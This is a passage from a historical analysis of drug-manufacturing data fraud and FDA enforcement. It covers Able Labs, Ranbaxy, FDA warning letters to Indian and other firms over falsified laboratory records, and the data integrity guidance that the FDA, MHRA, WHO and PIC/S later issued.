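Able stopped all shipments on May 19, 2005, and its share price fell 75% that day. It recalled its entire product line, 3,184 batches. Pink Sheet's *Able Labs To Withdraw Seven ANDAs* (2005) reports that Able also withdrew seven of its approved applications. The FDA wanted new applications with new data, which would have taken up to 18 months, and Able decided it could not survive that long. It filed for bankruptcy in July and sold nearly all its assets in December. A Redica account puts the number of approvals eventually withdrawn at about 50.

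Shah and three supervisors pleaded guilty to conspiracy in March 2007, and by August six managers had done so. Pink Sheet's *Able continues to plead guilty in criminal proceedings* quotes their account of a "secret project" to forge laboratory notebooks and win FDA approvals. They said the highest levels of the company had directed it.

### What Able shows about Part 11

The evidence against Able came from the audit trail in its laboratory's chromatography software, a feature that Part 11 was meant to bring about. Nobody could switch the audit trail off. LCGC Europe's *How Able Are You?* (2007) explains that the software also kept every result. If an analyst processed the same file three times, the database held three results, each with its own identifier and audit trail entry. The inspectors could therefore follow a sample from its first failure to the reported figure.

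But the first observation on the Form 483 faults Able's quality unit for failing to review the electronic data and the audit trails before it released batches. McDowall says this was the first time the FDA had cited a firm for not reviewing audit trails. The agency relied on the CGMP rule that a second person must review original records, and in effect decided that the original records now included the audit trail. In R&D World, McDowall adds that all the observations about Able's computer system came under the CGMP rules, not Part 11.

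So the critics of Part 11 had a point, because the FDA could punish a firm for faking electronic data without it. The 2003 retreat can't explain the fraud either, since prosecutors dated it from 1999. But the retreat relaxed the audit trail requirement, which proved valuable in laboratories. If Able's software had saved only the final result, inspectors would have had to guess the original settings and reprocess the files to see what an analyst had first obtained. The FDA might have done better to drop the requirement for minor systems and keep it for laboratory instruments. Its guidance called audit trails particularly appropriate where users routinely create, change or delete records, as they do in a chromatography laboratory, but left the decision to the firm.

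The insiders' tip gave the FDA a reason to compare the company's files with its reports. The failing results had been in those files for years, and any inspector who made the comparison could have found them. Without the files, the inspectors would have had one group of employees accusing another, and signed records that supported the accused. The FDA later made the comparison routine when it rewrote its instructions for pre-approval inspections in 2010 and added a data integrity audit as one of three objectives.

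### Ranbaxy and Dinesh Thakur

Ranbaxy, India's biggest drug maker, was far larger than Able. It sold in many countries and tested much of its output in plants that FDA inspectors seldom visited.

In 2004 the World Health Organization found the first sign of trouble at Vimta Labs, a contractor Ranbaxy had hired to run clinical tests of its AIDS medicines. It inspected the company on behalf of the South African government, a customer for the drugs. The Week's *Capping a scandal* (2019), an extract from Katherine Eban's book on the case, says the inspector uncovered "astonishing fraud". Eban's Fortune article *Dirty medicine* (2013) says test results from different patients were identical, as if photocopied.

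On August 18, 2004, Rajinder Kumar, Ranbaxy's head of research, showed the inspection report to Dinesh Thakur, who managed the company's research information. Kumar asked him to find out how much of Ranbaxy's other data was false.

Separate groups at Ranbaxy developed products for different parts of the world and rarely shared information. According to another extract from the book, published in ThePrint, no one fully knew how or even where the company had won its approvals. Thakur's team went back through years of filings in each market and checked them against the data the company held.

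Fortune's *The latest to claim fraud at generic Lipitor maker Ranbaxy* (2013) describes the results. Scientists had used cheaper ingredients than the filings described and manipulated test conditions. They had also bought brand-name drugs and tested those in place of Ranbaxy's copies, as Vitarine and Bolar had done in the 1980s. In late 2004 Kumar told a committee of the board, with the chief executive present, that the company had falsified data for more than 200 products.

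The board had more evidence than any regulator, and the company still did not correct the record. The Hans India's *Ranbaxy*, a review of the book, says the top executives already knew about the findings. It also describes employees who backdated documents and left them overnight in a steamy room so that inspectors would think they were old.

Thakur left the company in April 2005. That August he began writing to the FDA under a false name.

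### What the inspectors could confirm

In 2006, FDA inspectors found incomplete test records and a poor stability-testing programme at Ranbaxy's Indian plants in Paonta Sahib and Dewas. In a stability test, a firm keeps samples at a set temperature and humidity and analyses them at fixed intervals, such as three, six and nine months, to justify the expiry date on the package.

Ranbaxy reported stability tests to the FDA each year with dates at the proper intervals, but admitted in its guilty plea that many of the dates were false. Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013), a law firm's summary of the court papers, says that staff had run tests weeks or months after the dates they reported. They ran some tests that should have been months apart on the same day or within a few days of each other. Samples had also spent unknown periods in a refrigerator.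 Most drugs break down more slowly in the cold, so a refrigerated sample can pass a test that a tablet in a warm pharmacy would fail.

A reviewer in Washington who had only the annual report could not have detected any of this, because the dates and results in it were plausible. The FDA needed the laboratory's own records of when each test took place.

At the company's Batamandi unit, supervisors signed cleaning records to confirm that they had checked that staff had cleaned the equipment. The inspectors compared these signatures with a record from outside the production department, the handwritten log that guards at the gate kept of everyone who came and went. In 14 instances, according to the log, the person who signed was not on the site. Redica reprints this part of the FDA's 2008 warning letter.

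Ranbaxy replied that nobody had meant the gate log to be an accurate record of who was present. In the same paragraph, it relied on the log to show that one employee had been there on every other day he signed. It also conceded that another supervisor had not been present. He had believed he could sign for an activity without seeing it, and had asked a colleague to bring him the papers at Paonta Sahib.

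The guards were a second writer, meaning someone who records the same events as the main record but is not controlled by whoever keeps it. They had no reason to make their log agree with the cleaning records, and the people who signed for the cleaning probably never thought about the log. It was kept less carefully than a batch record, but it was more useful to the inspectors because the production staff had no part in keeping it. It could show that the signatures were false, but not whether the equipment was clean.

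### From import alert to guilty plea

In September 2008 the FDA placed more than 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs on import alert. In February 2009 it applied its Application Integrity Policy to applications that relied on data from Paonta Sahib.

The Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories* announced the decree in January 2012. The government said that Ranbaxy had backdated tests and submitted data on samples that did not exist. Under the decree, Ranbaxy could not make drugs for the US market at four plants until they met CGMP. The company also had to hire an outside data integrity expert to review its applications, and to withdraw those that contained false data.

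The *Ranbaxy consent decree agreement* (2012) covers any pending or approved application that contained data from Paonta Sahib or Dewas. The company could ask the FDA to exempt an application if the data from those plants was trivial or had played no part in the approval, but its outside expert had to certify this first. Ranbaxy had to show why each application should be exempt, whereas the FDA had carried the burden of proof in the Naprosyn case.

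The decree also set penalties for further falsification, which McDowall gives as $3 million for each false data set, up to $30 million. Ranbaxy gave up any claim to 180 days of exclusive sales on three pending products, according to RAPS's *DOJ Files Groundbreaking Consent Decree*. That period without other generic competitors is often a generic drug's most profitable. McCulloch and colleagues report that the FDA withdrew 27 of the company's approvals later in 2012. In January 2014 the agency extended the decree to another Ranbaxy plant, where inspectors had found staff overwriting data files.

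On May 13, 2013, Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies. Three were for selling adulterated drugs and failing to report problems with them, and four were for making false statements to the FDA. The penalty was $150 million in criminal fines and forfeiture and $350 million to settle civil claims, according to the Justice Department announcement in HHS OIG's *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million* (2013). Ranbaxy also admitted that it had not promptly told the FDA when drugs failed. It kept distributing an acne drug for thirteen months after a failed stability test, according to *Ranbaxy to Pay $500 Million for cGMP Violations*.

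The plea covered certain batches of certain drugs and the false dates in some annual reports. The allegation in Kumar's presentation was much wider, covering 200 products. Because the company settled, no court tested that wider allegation, and Eban's account of it rests on insiders and internal documents.

The civil claims began with Thakur, who sued under the US False Claims Act. The act lets a private person sue on the government's behalf over money it paid out because of fraud, and keep a share of the recovery. Skadden's *Takeaways from largest drug safety settlement* (2013) dates his suit to April 2007. It stayed under seal until the day of the plea. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty* puts his share at about $48.6 million.

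He had first written to the FDA almost eight years earlier. The import alert came three years after he wrote, and the consent decree more than six. Meanwhile, the company kept selling drugs in the United States, and in November 2011 the FDA approved its generic version of Lipitor, a cholesterol drug and one of the world's best-selling medicines.

Able stopped shipping 17 days after the inspectors arrived. Its plant was in New Jersey, the people who reported the fraud still held senior posts, and the software had kept every failing result. Thakur had already left Ranbaxy, whose executives knew of his findings and kept them from regulators. The FDA had to rebuild the case from plants on another continent, where it could not count on finding the original data. A good tip probably gets faster results when the firm's systems have kept records that can confirm it.

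## 2013 to 2018: what warning letters found in laboratory data

When Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in May 2013, the FDA was already finding similar problems at other Indian drug makers. *Indian API Manufacturer Accused of Fabricating Manufacturing, Quality Data* (Gaffney, 2014) counts at least nine warning letters that the agency sent to Indian firms about poor control of their data from then until February 2014. These letters describe individual files, vials and waste bags, often with dates and times. They are probably the most detailed public account of how laboratories falsify records and how inspectors find out.

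### Wockhardt, March 2013

Wockhardt, a Mumbai company, made about 110 generic products for the American market. On March 18, 2013, FDA investigators began a five-day inspection of its plant at Waluj, near Aurangabad. One of them, Peter Baker, had come to check an area that made a sterile injectable cancer drug. He repeatedly asked whether any other part of the site made sterile drugs for the United States, and company officials assured him that none did, according to an extract from Eban's *Bottle of Lies* in Outlook Business. The FDA later wrote that the plant made a product for export to the United States and did not disclose it until the investigators found it themselves (Gaffney, 2013, *Warning Letter to Wockhardt Details Extraordinary Failures, Efforts to Deceive FDA Inspectors*).

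On the first day, the investigators found unofficial records for about 75 batches of injectable drugs, torn in half, in a waste area. The records came from visual inspection, in which staff check filled vials and count the defective ones. Automated Systems Blog's *Quality systems?* reprints this part of the letter. In some batches, up to 14% of the vials had defects, including glass particles, fibres and faulty seals. The official records listed those batches as within the limit. Wockhardt's procedures required an investigation whenever a batch exceeded the limit, but a senior production officer said nobody carried one out.

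The investigator asked a quality assurance employee to bring him the torn records. The employee came back with different papers and, when pressed, said, "No, this is all of the records." The investigator returned to the waste area and found the originals in another bag.

A manager then said staff had used unofficial forms "one or two times", although the inspectors had just found forms for about 75 batches. Other employees said the manager required the forms and regularly reviewed them himself. He then admitted that he had lied.

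The manager could presumably use the forms to see the real defect count before anyone entered a figure in the official record. The official record failed the ALCOA test because it was not original, since the torn sheet was the first record of the count, and because it was inaccurate for the failing batches. But it was legible and complete in form, and a reviewer who saw nothing else would have had no reason to doubt it. The deception was discovered because the waste containing the torn sheet had not yet left the plant.

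Investigators found unofficial records at other companies too. In November 2013, they found about ten waste bags of torn manufacturing records at a Sun Pharmaceutical plant in Karkhadi, India. They compared six torn forms, which staff used to extend deadlines for fixing known problems, with the official files and found that three had no official copy. BioSpace's *FDA Slams Sun Pharmaceutical Industries Ltd For Continued Violations At Plant* (2014) reproduces the FDA's letter. *FDA Finds Falsified Data, Serious Mold and Decaying Frogs at Pharmaceutical Company* (Gaffney, 2014) reports that Marck Biosciences, also in India, kept unofficial visual inspection records that differed from the batch records its quality unit saw. In December 2015, more than two years after the Waluj inspection, the FDA found shredded records at Wockhardt's plant in Ankleshwar. Staff there also kept unofficial notebooks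 that disagreed with the official data, according to RAPS's *FDA Warns Wockhardt for Destroying CGMP Documents*.

### The law on obstructed inspections

Wockhardt's staff obstructed the inspection in other ways. An investigator asked at least six times for a tablet's test data, and the company handed it over only at the closing meeting, without explanation. In the glassware washing area, investigators found vials with partial labels or none. When they asked an analyst what the vials contained, the analyst began emptying them into the sink.

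Missing records already violated CGMP. A late answer or an empty vial was harder to fit under those rules, and a firm with something to hide might have done better to destroy the evidence than to let an inspector see it. Congress addressed this in the Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012. The law treats a plant's drugs as adulterated, whatever their quality, if the plant's owner or operator delays, denies or limits an inspection or refuses to let inspectors in.

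The FDA wrote that Wockhardt had "prevented any determination of the contents" of the vials and had therefore limited the inspection, so it did not have to prove what they contained (Balakrishnan, 2013, *Why Wockhardt's Waluj facility is under lens*). In July 2013, the agency also issued draft guidance on what counts as delaying or limiting an inspection. *Wockhardt Limited, Aurangabad, India Receives Warning Letter (7/18/13)* (Friedman, 2013) called the Wockhardt letter a "poster child" for that guidance.

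The FDA had put the Waluj plant on import alert in May, two months before the letter. The plant was still on the list in November 2025, according to ProPublica's *Wockhardt Limited*. Britain's medicines regulator inspected the plant separately and ordered a recall. Taylor reports that the regulator found rewritten staff training records, so the two agencies found different false documents there.

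The FDA also used the 2012 law against Fresenius Kabi Oncology, an Indian subsidiary of the German company Fresenius, which made ingredients for cancer drugs at Kalyani in West Bengal. FDA investigators visited in January 2013. Gaffney (2013), in *FDA Cracks Down on Indian Manufacturers*, lists what they met:

- An employee denied several times that he had run tests outside the official record. The company later admitted that he had.
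- The company said that all test files went automatically to a central server. Investigators found raw data in folders on computer desktops that was not on the server.
- An investigator saw foreign material inside a machine, and staff delayed his access until someone had cleaned it. An employee said he had seen "a reflection of the light", but an internal report confirmed the material and contained an instruction to clean the machine.
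- An employee tried to hide manufacturing records in his pocket.

In the most serious obstruction, the plant's managers ordered staff, before the investigators arrived, to take computers and paper records off the site and delete spreadsheets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indian Cancer Drug Manufacturer to Pay $50 Million*. *Fresenius Kabi pays $50 million to settle criminal charges* (Oakes, 2021), citing the warning letter, reports that staff also removed chromatographs and had apparently done so during past inspections.

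The FDA learned about the missing chromatographs and computers from the company. Fresenius (2013) stated that it had found many of the data problems itself after the inspection and had reported them to the agency. Eight years later the subsidiary pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor for failing to provide records to investigators, and a judge ordered it to pay a $30 million fine and forfeit another $20 million. The 2012 law penalizes obstruction once the FDA knows about it, but inspectors are unlikely to notice that a machine is missing if they have never seen it.

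### Trial injections

The laboratory equivalent of Wockhardt's torn forms was the trial injection. An analyst injects a sample into the chromatograph and looks at the result before starting the official test. If the result passes, the analyst runs the sample again under its official name. If it fails, the analyst can prepare another sample, change a setting or try again.

Trial injections are a way of testing into compliance, but Barr had recorded its failing results, and the dispute in court was about what they meant. A trial injection is run before the official record begins, so that record contains no failing result for the analyst to report or the firm to investigate. The official result may even have all five ALCOA qualities, because a named analyst ran a real sample at the stated time and kept the original file. The record is incomplete only because it omits the earlier test, and completeness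 appears only in the longer ALCOA+ list.

For example, an employee at Sun's Karkhadi plant ran a series of samples from a stability study on August 26, 2011 and then deleted the raw data. The next day the laboratory tested the same batch for unknown impurities and reported that it passed. Investigators found the trial data, in which the batch had failed several times. Staff had named the trial samples with the last three digits of the batch numbers to link them to the official tests, and the investigators used the names to do the same.

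The investigators counted 5,301 deleted chromatograms on one computer that controlled two chromatographs. Many were trial injections of batches. Sun's review later found 47 apparent trial injections with results outside the limits, and the company had sold some of those batches in the United States. Sun retested samples from the batches, but the FDA objected that it had not explained why the first results failed or why it was entitled to discard them.

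Some firms defended trial injections as a way to check that a chromatograph had settled and was ready to use. Hospira, which made injectable drugs in Italy, told the FDA that it used a folder called "Test" for this purpose. Unger Consulting's *GMP Drug Warning Letters Issued in Calendar Year 2015* (2016) reprints the agency's reply that no recognised method calls for trial injections of samples. Analysts already have standards for checking an instrument. Injecting a sample from the batch also shows whether the batch will pass, which a laboratory does not need to know to check its equipment.

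The investigators also had evidence that Hospira's explanation was incomplete. When one unit failed a content uniformity test, the laboratory reran the sample on another instrument, left the repeat injections out of its records and later deleted the raw data files. Some of the trial data that analysts had deleted from the "Test" folder survived in back-up files, which the system periodically overwrote.

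Some analysts disguised trial injections by giving them false names. Investigators inspected Wockhardt's Chikalthana and Waluj plants in July 2013, and the FDA sent a second warning letter that November. One batch had failed its trial and passed the official test shortly afterwards. *In Second Warning Letter to Wockhardt, FDA Alleges Rampant and Familiar Quality* (Gaffney, 2013) reports that analysts had labelled trial samples as standards, apparently to hide them. A file with a false label fails the accuracy test even if every number in it is correct. The FDA relied partly on Wockhardt's written reply, which the agency thought essentially confirmed that the laboratory had used real samples.

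Wockhardt's managers confirmed that staff had deleted other trial files during an internal audit, which the company had started because of the March inspection. BioPharm International's *Wockhardt Receives FDA Warning Letter* (2013) reports that the investigators found records of similar injections for at least four products in default folders on the hard drive, where the software had presumably saved them automatically.

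At another Indian firm, Micro Labs, the position of a vial showed that analysts had mislabelled injections. During a test of how quickly tablets dissolve, the laboratory ran two extra injections from vial 15 and labelled them "STD", for standard. It then injected the same vial a third time and reported the result as "Sample 6", though the vial cannot have held both a standard and a sample.

At Apotex Research, the Indian subsidiary of a Canadian company, investigators found a folder named "WASH". Managers said it was for rinsing the column with blank solvent, and an analyst said it contained no standards or samples. It held 3,353 results. One, titled "19", was a trial of a tablet batch that the laboratory officially tested on December 19, 2013. The trial showed an impurity above the limit. The company suggested that the analyst might have picked up an old vial by mistake. The FDA doubted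 this because the only support was the analyst's memory about six months later.

### Deleted files and reset clocks

Sun's gas chromatography software numbered the files in a folder in order and reused the number of any file that an analyst deleted or moved. Deleting a file usually leaves a gap in the numbering, but if an analyst deleted a failing test saved as file 5, the next test became file 5 and a reviewer saw an unbroken series. The software kept no audit trail of deletions. The investigators recovered the deleted files from the computer and found that their creation times and data differed from those of the official files with the same names.

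Ipca Laboratories, a Mumbai company that made drugs and drug ingredients, had audit trails that recorded more. The FDA's *Ipca Laboratories Limited 1/29/16* (2016) covers inspections of three plants in 2014. At the Ratlam plant, an analyst had stopped a test in June 2013 without giving a reason and injected the sample again. The system deleted the first result automatically, and the laboratory reported the second, which passed. The audit trail still listed the first injection, but the inspectors could not see its result because the laboratory no longer had the original record.

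Analysts at Ratlam also had administrator rights on their computers, which they used to change the clock. In one stability test, someone had apparently backdated injections made on or after June 18, 2013 to June 12, then reprocessed the data to get a pass. One analyst told the inspectors that after a failed test, staff would turn back the clock and "re-integrate to achieve passing results", which meant redrawing the baseline, as in the tablet test.

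The record was then no longer contemporaneous, although it was dated as if it were. Because the laboratory still had the raw data files, the inspectors were able to expose the redrawn baselines by asking Ipca's staff to reprocess the files with appropriate settings. The results fell outside the limits.

An analyst at Yunnan Hande Bio-Tech, a Chinese maker of drug ingredients, tested one lot on April 2, 2014, then changed the sample name in the file and used the result to release two earlier lots, according to an FDA letter of April 2015 in Unger Consulting's collection. The test used an infrared instrument, which confirms the identity of a substance by measuring which wavelengths of light it absorbs. The measurement was real but filed under a false name, as with the borrowed pills in the generic drug scandal.

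The infrared instrument had no access controls or active audit trail. The company admitted the change in a letter of May 1, two weeks after the inspection, and said its reviewers would in future compare results across lots from the same period. This might catch a reused result, since separate measurements are rarely identical. The FDA was not satisfied, because the company had not checked whether staff had done the same on its chromatographs.

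In the other cases below, investigators also compared a record with something its writer had overlooked. These cases come from the FDA's letter to Ipca, from Unger Consulting and, for Canton Laboratories, from Gaffney.

| Firm | What staff did | Quality that failed | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro Labs, India | Chose which results to print from an instrument whose audit trail was off | Attributable: nobody could trace a change or deletion to a person | A note by the head of quality control conceding that the printouts might be incomplete |
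| VUAB Pharma, Czech Republic | Shared one login and password across the laboratory | Attributable | Printed chromatograms that did not match the protocol for checking the instrument; the back-up discs were unreadable |
| Ipca, India | Filled in a refrigerator's temperature log days late | Contemporaneous | An inspector saw that the log stopped at July 9, and later the same day it ran to July 13 |
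| Ipca, India | Made a false culture plate during the inspection to replace a missing one | Accurate | The handwriting differed from that on every other plate |
| Canton Laboratories, India | Kept almost none of the raw data from one instrument | Original | 38 files on the hard drive, although analysts said they had run more than 400 analyses |
| Transox, United States | Recorded oxygen purity results from an analyser that nobody used | Accurate | Cobwebs between the analyser and the wall |

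The Ipca analyst who kept the temperature log said three times that she had written each entry on the proper day. Her supervisor later admitted telling her to fill it in afterwards.

Transox filled oxygen cylinders, and its purity results were all identical. When the investigator asked why, the firm said it had copied them from its supplier's certificates. But the investigator found that Transox had recorded 99.9% for one lot when the certificate gave 99.74%. Results that look too good can also prompt scrutiny. RAPS (2013) describes a letter in which investigators noticed that total impurities had fallen in many of a firm's latest tests, regardless of when it ran them.

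Only one of these traces, the supplier's certificate, came from outside the firm. The firms themselves left the others, such as back-ups, vial positions and torn paper, and a more thorough firm could have removed most of them.

### Falsification and checkbox compliance

Some of these acts, such as setting a laboratory clock back six days or forging a culture plate, can only be deliberate. A laboratory may share logins or leave audit trails off just to save time or money, but the same weaknesses are useful to a dishonest firm. An inspector who finds them often cannot tell whether the firm is careless or dishonest.

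Other firms had the right written rules but did not follow them. At Mahendra Chemicals in India, staff had put "Do Not Delete Any Data" notes on two computer monitors, but investigators found copies of raw data files in the recycle bin of the computer connected to an instrument. Several of the laboratory's systems had no passwords.

Micro Labs approved a written procedure in February 2014 to end trial injections, and its managers told the FDA that the practice had stopped that month. An audit trail showed another trial injection on March 22, in the middle of a stability test. The quality unit had not noticed it. At Ipca's other two plants, the quality unit reviewed only printouts, so it could not have seen the trial injections or the overwritten files.

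Ipca's quality unit did look at the audit trails once. On August 5, 2013, an anonymous email warned it that "Falsification is going on" in the laboratory, and the company opened an investigation five days later. In the first phase, staff reviewed the January to August audit trails of two gas chromatographs. They found several examples of poor data management, classed none as critical, and closed the phase on November 27.

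During a five-day inspection in July 2014, an FDA inspector read the same audit trails and found altered clocks, manipulated settings, interrupted tests and overwritten results. Ipca's quality assurance manager agreed that these would count as critical under the company's own system. Ipca had finished the second phase of its internal investigation, on liquid chromatographs, that May and concluded that staff did not follow good documentation practices and knew too little about Part 11. The inspector found deleted and missing injections in the same data.

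The second conclusion treated reported falsification as a training problem. Perhaps the reviewers checked whether analysts had followed documentation rules without asking what a dishonest analyst would have done. Or perhaps nobody wanted the more serious answer, since it would have cast doubt on batches already on sale. The letter supports either explanation, because the FDA criticised both the rigour of the investigation and management's failure to act on it. Ipca conceded in its reply that it had not identified every case of manipulation.

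Apotex told the FDA that it had found no malicious pattern, no deletion and no attempt to replace failing data with passing data. The FDA's complaint was that analysts had run trial injections, ignored failures and retested without an investigation, and it replied that it had not accused the company of deleting anything. For one tablet's dissolution tests, the laboratory had left 2,803 of 44,643 injection results, about 6%, out of its official data. Under CGMP the FDA did not need to show why the laboratory did this. That makes enforcement easier, but it also means that a warning letter often leaves open whether the firm was dishonest or badly run.

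When investigators returned to Fresenius Kabi Oncology's Kalyani plant in May 2017, they found that the written procedure was also at fault. A chromatograph tests a series of vials automatically, and analysts were watching the results on screen. The procedure allowed them to stop the run if a result appeared to be outside the limits. The FDA's *Fresenius Kabi Oncology Ltd* (2017) counts about 248 interrupted runs. The quality control manager confirmed that analysts stopped a test when they "expect to invalidate" it later. The FDA held that an unexpected result is not evidence of a laboratory error and that the run should continue to the end.

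Fresenius Kabi said that analysts had stopped the tests for technical reasons and that its ingredients met their specifications, according to RAPS's *FDA Warns Fresenius Kabi API Manufacturing Plant*. The example the FDA described in detail involved no malfunction. An internal auditor checking whether staff followed the procedure would have found that they did.

### What the letters cannot show

The FDA's warning letters cover only plants that the agency inspected, and it chose many of those plants because it was already concerned about them or their country. Unger Consulting counted 19 drug manufacturing letters in 2015 that followed inspections outside the United States. Fifteen of them (79%) cited data integrity, and ten of those fifteen went to firms in India. Unger attributes India's large share partly to the FDA's increased focus on India and China as suppliers. The 79% figure does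 not measure the share of foreign plants that falsify data, because it leaves out plants that passed inspection or were never inspected.

The count of warning letters depends on which ones are included. Schwartz (2016), in *Our First of Many Drug cGMP Compliance Updates*, found data integrity problems in 18 of 23 letters that year, apparently leaving out the 27 that Unger counted for compounding pharmacies, which mix medicines to order. He also counted 42 letters in 2011. The falling total and the high share of data cases could mean that firms had become worse at keeping records, or that inspectors had learned where to look. The letters alone are not enough to tell which.

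A plant that has received no warning letter may still have problems. ProPublica lists inspections of Wockhardt's Waluj plant in 2009 and January 2012 that found faults, which the FDA left the company to correct voluntarily. Investigators found the torn records fourteen months after the second inspection. Some of the problems probably began before January 2012, but the public record does not establish this.

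The letters also give the FDA's side. A firm's reply appears mostly as the agency summarises it before explaining why it is inadequate. Courts tested few of these findings. The agency blacks out most drug names, limits and results, so an outside reader can see that a batch failed but usually not by how much. The letters rarely contain evidence that a patient received a defective drug.

Warning letters arrive long after the practices they describe. The first of Ipca's three inspections took place in July 2014, and its letter came in January 2016. In Outsourcing-Pharma's *Ipca not surprised by US FDA warning at three Indian API plants* (2016), a company spokesman said of the letter that "there is nothing new in it". The 2015 data integrity letters came about 6 to 18 months after the inspections, and the tests they describe were often a year or two older than that. A letter from 2016 may therefore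 describe laboratory practice from 2013.

Finally, investigators can describe only the methods they detected, which are the ones that left evidence. The FDA learned from Fresenius itself that staff had taken chromatographs off the site. Staff had apparently done the same during earlier inspections, when investigators would have seen a laboratory with fewer machines and no sign that any were missing.

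## 2015 to 2021: the controls regulators asked for

The FDA's warning letters told individual firms what they had done wrong. From 2015, regulators also wrote guidance for the whole industry. Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published *Good manufacturing practice* in 2015. The FDA published draft guidance in April 2016 and a final version, with 18 questions and answers, in December 2018.

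The FDA said it wrote the guidance because its inspectors were finding more lapses. *Data Integrity Q&A* (Mezher, 2018) quotes Scott Gottlieb, then the agency's commissioner, as saying that deception caused some lapses but inadequate processes and systems caused more. Gottlieb gave no figures, and the warning letters often do not establish the cause. The controls therefore had to stop careless analysts from losing data and dishonest ones from hiding it.

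The guidance is not law. The FDA generally writes "must" where a regulation already requires something and "should" where it is only recommending it. For example, firms must be able to trace a change to one person, but the FDA only recommends that system administrators be independent. The law firm Alston & Bird says in its advisory *New Guidance Refines FDA's Thinking on Data Integrity* (2018) that the FDA cited more regulations in the final version than in the draft. The firm connects this to the government's position at the time that agencies could not take enforcement action based on guidance.

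### The FDA's controls, one by one

If several analysts share a login, the audit trail shows the same user name for all of them, and nobody can tell who changed a result. The FDA therefore expects an individual login for anyone who can change data or settings. Staff may share a read-only account, but they cannot use it to sign off a review, because the firm must be able to trace the review to one person too.

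An individual login does not help much if its owner can delete files or reset the clock, as analysts at Ipca could. The FDA recommends that firms give administrator rights only to people independent of those responsible for the content of the records. A computer administrator outside the laboratory usually has less to gain when a batch passes. The FDA also recommends keeping a list of who has which rights.

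Software may hold a result in temporary memory until the analyst saves it. According to the MHRA's *'GXP' Data Integrity Guidance and Definitions* (2018), the audit trail records the user name and time only when the analyst saves. An analyst could view a failing result, close it without saving and leave no entry. The FDA therefore expects the software to save chromatographic data after each injection, instead of at the end of a series. This includes injections that an analyst stopped early, which the firm should investigate and justify, as Fresenius Kabi would have had to do for every run its analysts interrupted.

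The same principle applies to paper records. As in the Barr ruling, analysts may not write data on scraps of paper and copy it into a notebook later.

Blank forms are a risk because anyone with a spare one can rewrite a bad page and discard the original. The FDA suggests that firms issue forms in numbered sets and reconcile them after use. If a laboratory receives forms 1 to 20 and returns only 19, someone has to explain the missing one. Staff should keep a spoiled form, with a written reason for replacing it. Bound notebooks with numbered, stamped pages work similarly, because a torn-out page leaves a gap in the numbering and an unofficial notebook has no stamp.

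Several controls deal with results that a laboratory might prefer not to report. The quality unit must see invalidated results and the investigation, so that it can judge whether the reason for invalidating them is sound. If analysts reprocess a chromatogram, the firm must keep every result, because the final one alone would not show how many attempts they made.

The FDA also addressed the trial injections that Hospira had defended as a way to check its instruments. A laboratory that uses a real sample for such a check should take it from a different batch, establish its properties beforehand and follow a written procedure. The analyst then cannot learn from the check whether the batch under test will pass.

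Laboratories may not keep a printout in place of a file that a reviewer could reprocess. The FDA notes that a printout from an infrared instrument may omit the part of the spectrum that shows a contaminant. The agency still accepts printouts from simple balances and pH meters when the printout is the original record. In 2003 it let firms move records to paper if the copy preserved their content and meaning. By 2018 it held that a chromatograph printout could not do this.

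Under the FDA's final guidance, the people who review a record should review its audit trail at the same time and as often. If a regulation requires a check after each significant manufacturing step, they should review the audit trail then too. They must review laboratory data before the firm releases the batch. Where no regulation sets a frequency, the firm sets one according to the risk. In the draft, the FDA had asked for review before final approval of the record, and Alston & Bird call the change to "after each significant step" subtle but significant.

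The FDA's last control in this group concerns tips, which exposed Able and Ranbaxy. A firm must investigate suspected falsification under its formal quality system, whoever reported it and whether or not it was deliberate. The investigation has to cover the effect on patients, products and data, the root cause, and the corrections needed. It leaves records that an inspector can read, which an informal conversation between managers may not. The FDA's draft mentioned only internal tips, but the final version added other "information", which Alston & Bird take to include findings from internal audits and outside assessors.

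### The British, WHO and PIC/S guidance

The MHRA expanded its guide in 2018 to cover clinical trials, laboratory studies and distribution as well as manufacturing. The WHO published guidance in 2016 and replaced it with a shorter text in 2021. In *Comments on WHO Working Document QAS/19.819/Rev.1* (2020), the industry body ISPE objected to the cuts, fearing the loss of advice on electronic records and on the difference between fixed and reprocessable data. The final WHO text still defines both kinds of data.

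*Good Practices for Data Management and Integrity in Regulated GMP/GDP Environments* is the longest of these documents, at 63 pages. The Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a body through which national inspectorates agree on common methods, wrote it mainly for inspectors. It took effect on July 1, 2021 (PIC/S (2021)).

The British, WHO and PIC/S texts agree on most points, partly because some of the same officials worked on them. The MHRA (2016) reported that it had supported the WHO's drafting and was co-leading, with Australia's regulator, a PIC/S working group that included fourteen authorities from four continents. The agreement gives firms consistent instructions, but it is weak evidence that the controls work because the regulators did not reach their conclusions independently.

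**ALCOA+.** PIC/S follows the WHO in using the longer ALCOA+ list and defines each added quality. A complete record has all the information critical to recreating an event. Consistent records follow a standard order and format, enduring records last for the whole retention period, and available records are ready whenever a reviewer or inspector needs them. The MHRA kept the shorter acronym, ALCOA, and said its expectations were the same under either one.

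Completeness is the quality most relevant to trial injections. To check it, the MHRA wants reviewers to ask whether a set of data is the only one the activity produced. The WHO wants them to look everywhere data may have been stored, including places that may hold deleted or rejected results. A reviewer who did this at Sun or Apotex would have had a good chance of finding the folders of trial data.

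**Review in proportion to risk.** PIC/S bases the level of control on how much the data matter to a decision about the product and how easily someone could change or delete them without the firm noticing. A tablet's drug content, for example, usually matters more than how easily it crumbles. The WHO gives the example of an analyst who forgets to date a worksheet after weighing a sample. The risk is low if the balance printout and the logbook both contain the date, but higher if no other record shows it.

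On this basis, reviewers can skip some material. The MHRA does not expect firms to run routine forensic checks on data or to review every login and keystroke. Periodic audits should look for the weaknesses that daily review misses. PIC/S says that if software prevents users from changing a setting, reviewers may not need to examine the related audit trail in detail.

This saves work, but the firm assesses its own risk and can give a low score to records it would rather not examine. PIC/S tells inspectors that a firm claiming to have "no risk" has probably not assessed it properly. Another problem is that seemingly unimportant records can expose false ones. Ranbaxy's gate log had no direct bearing on drug quality, but it exposed false signatures on cleaning records. The FDA says in a footnote to its guidance that it routinely asks for records not created to satisfy CGMP, such as shipping records,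 if they can help reconstruct an activity.

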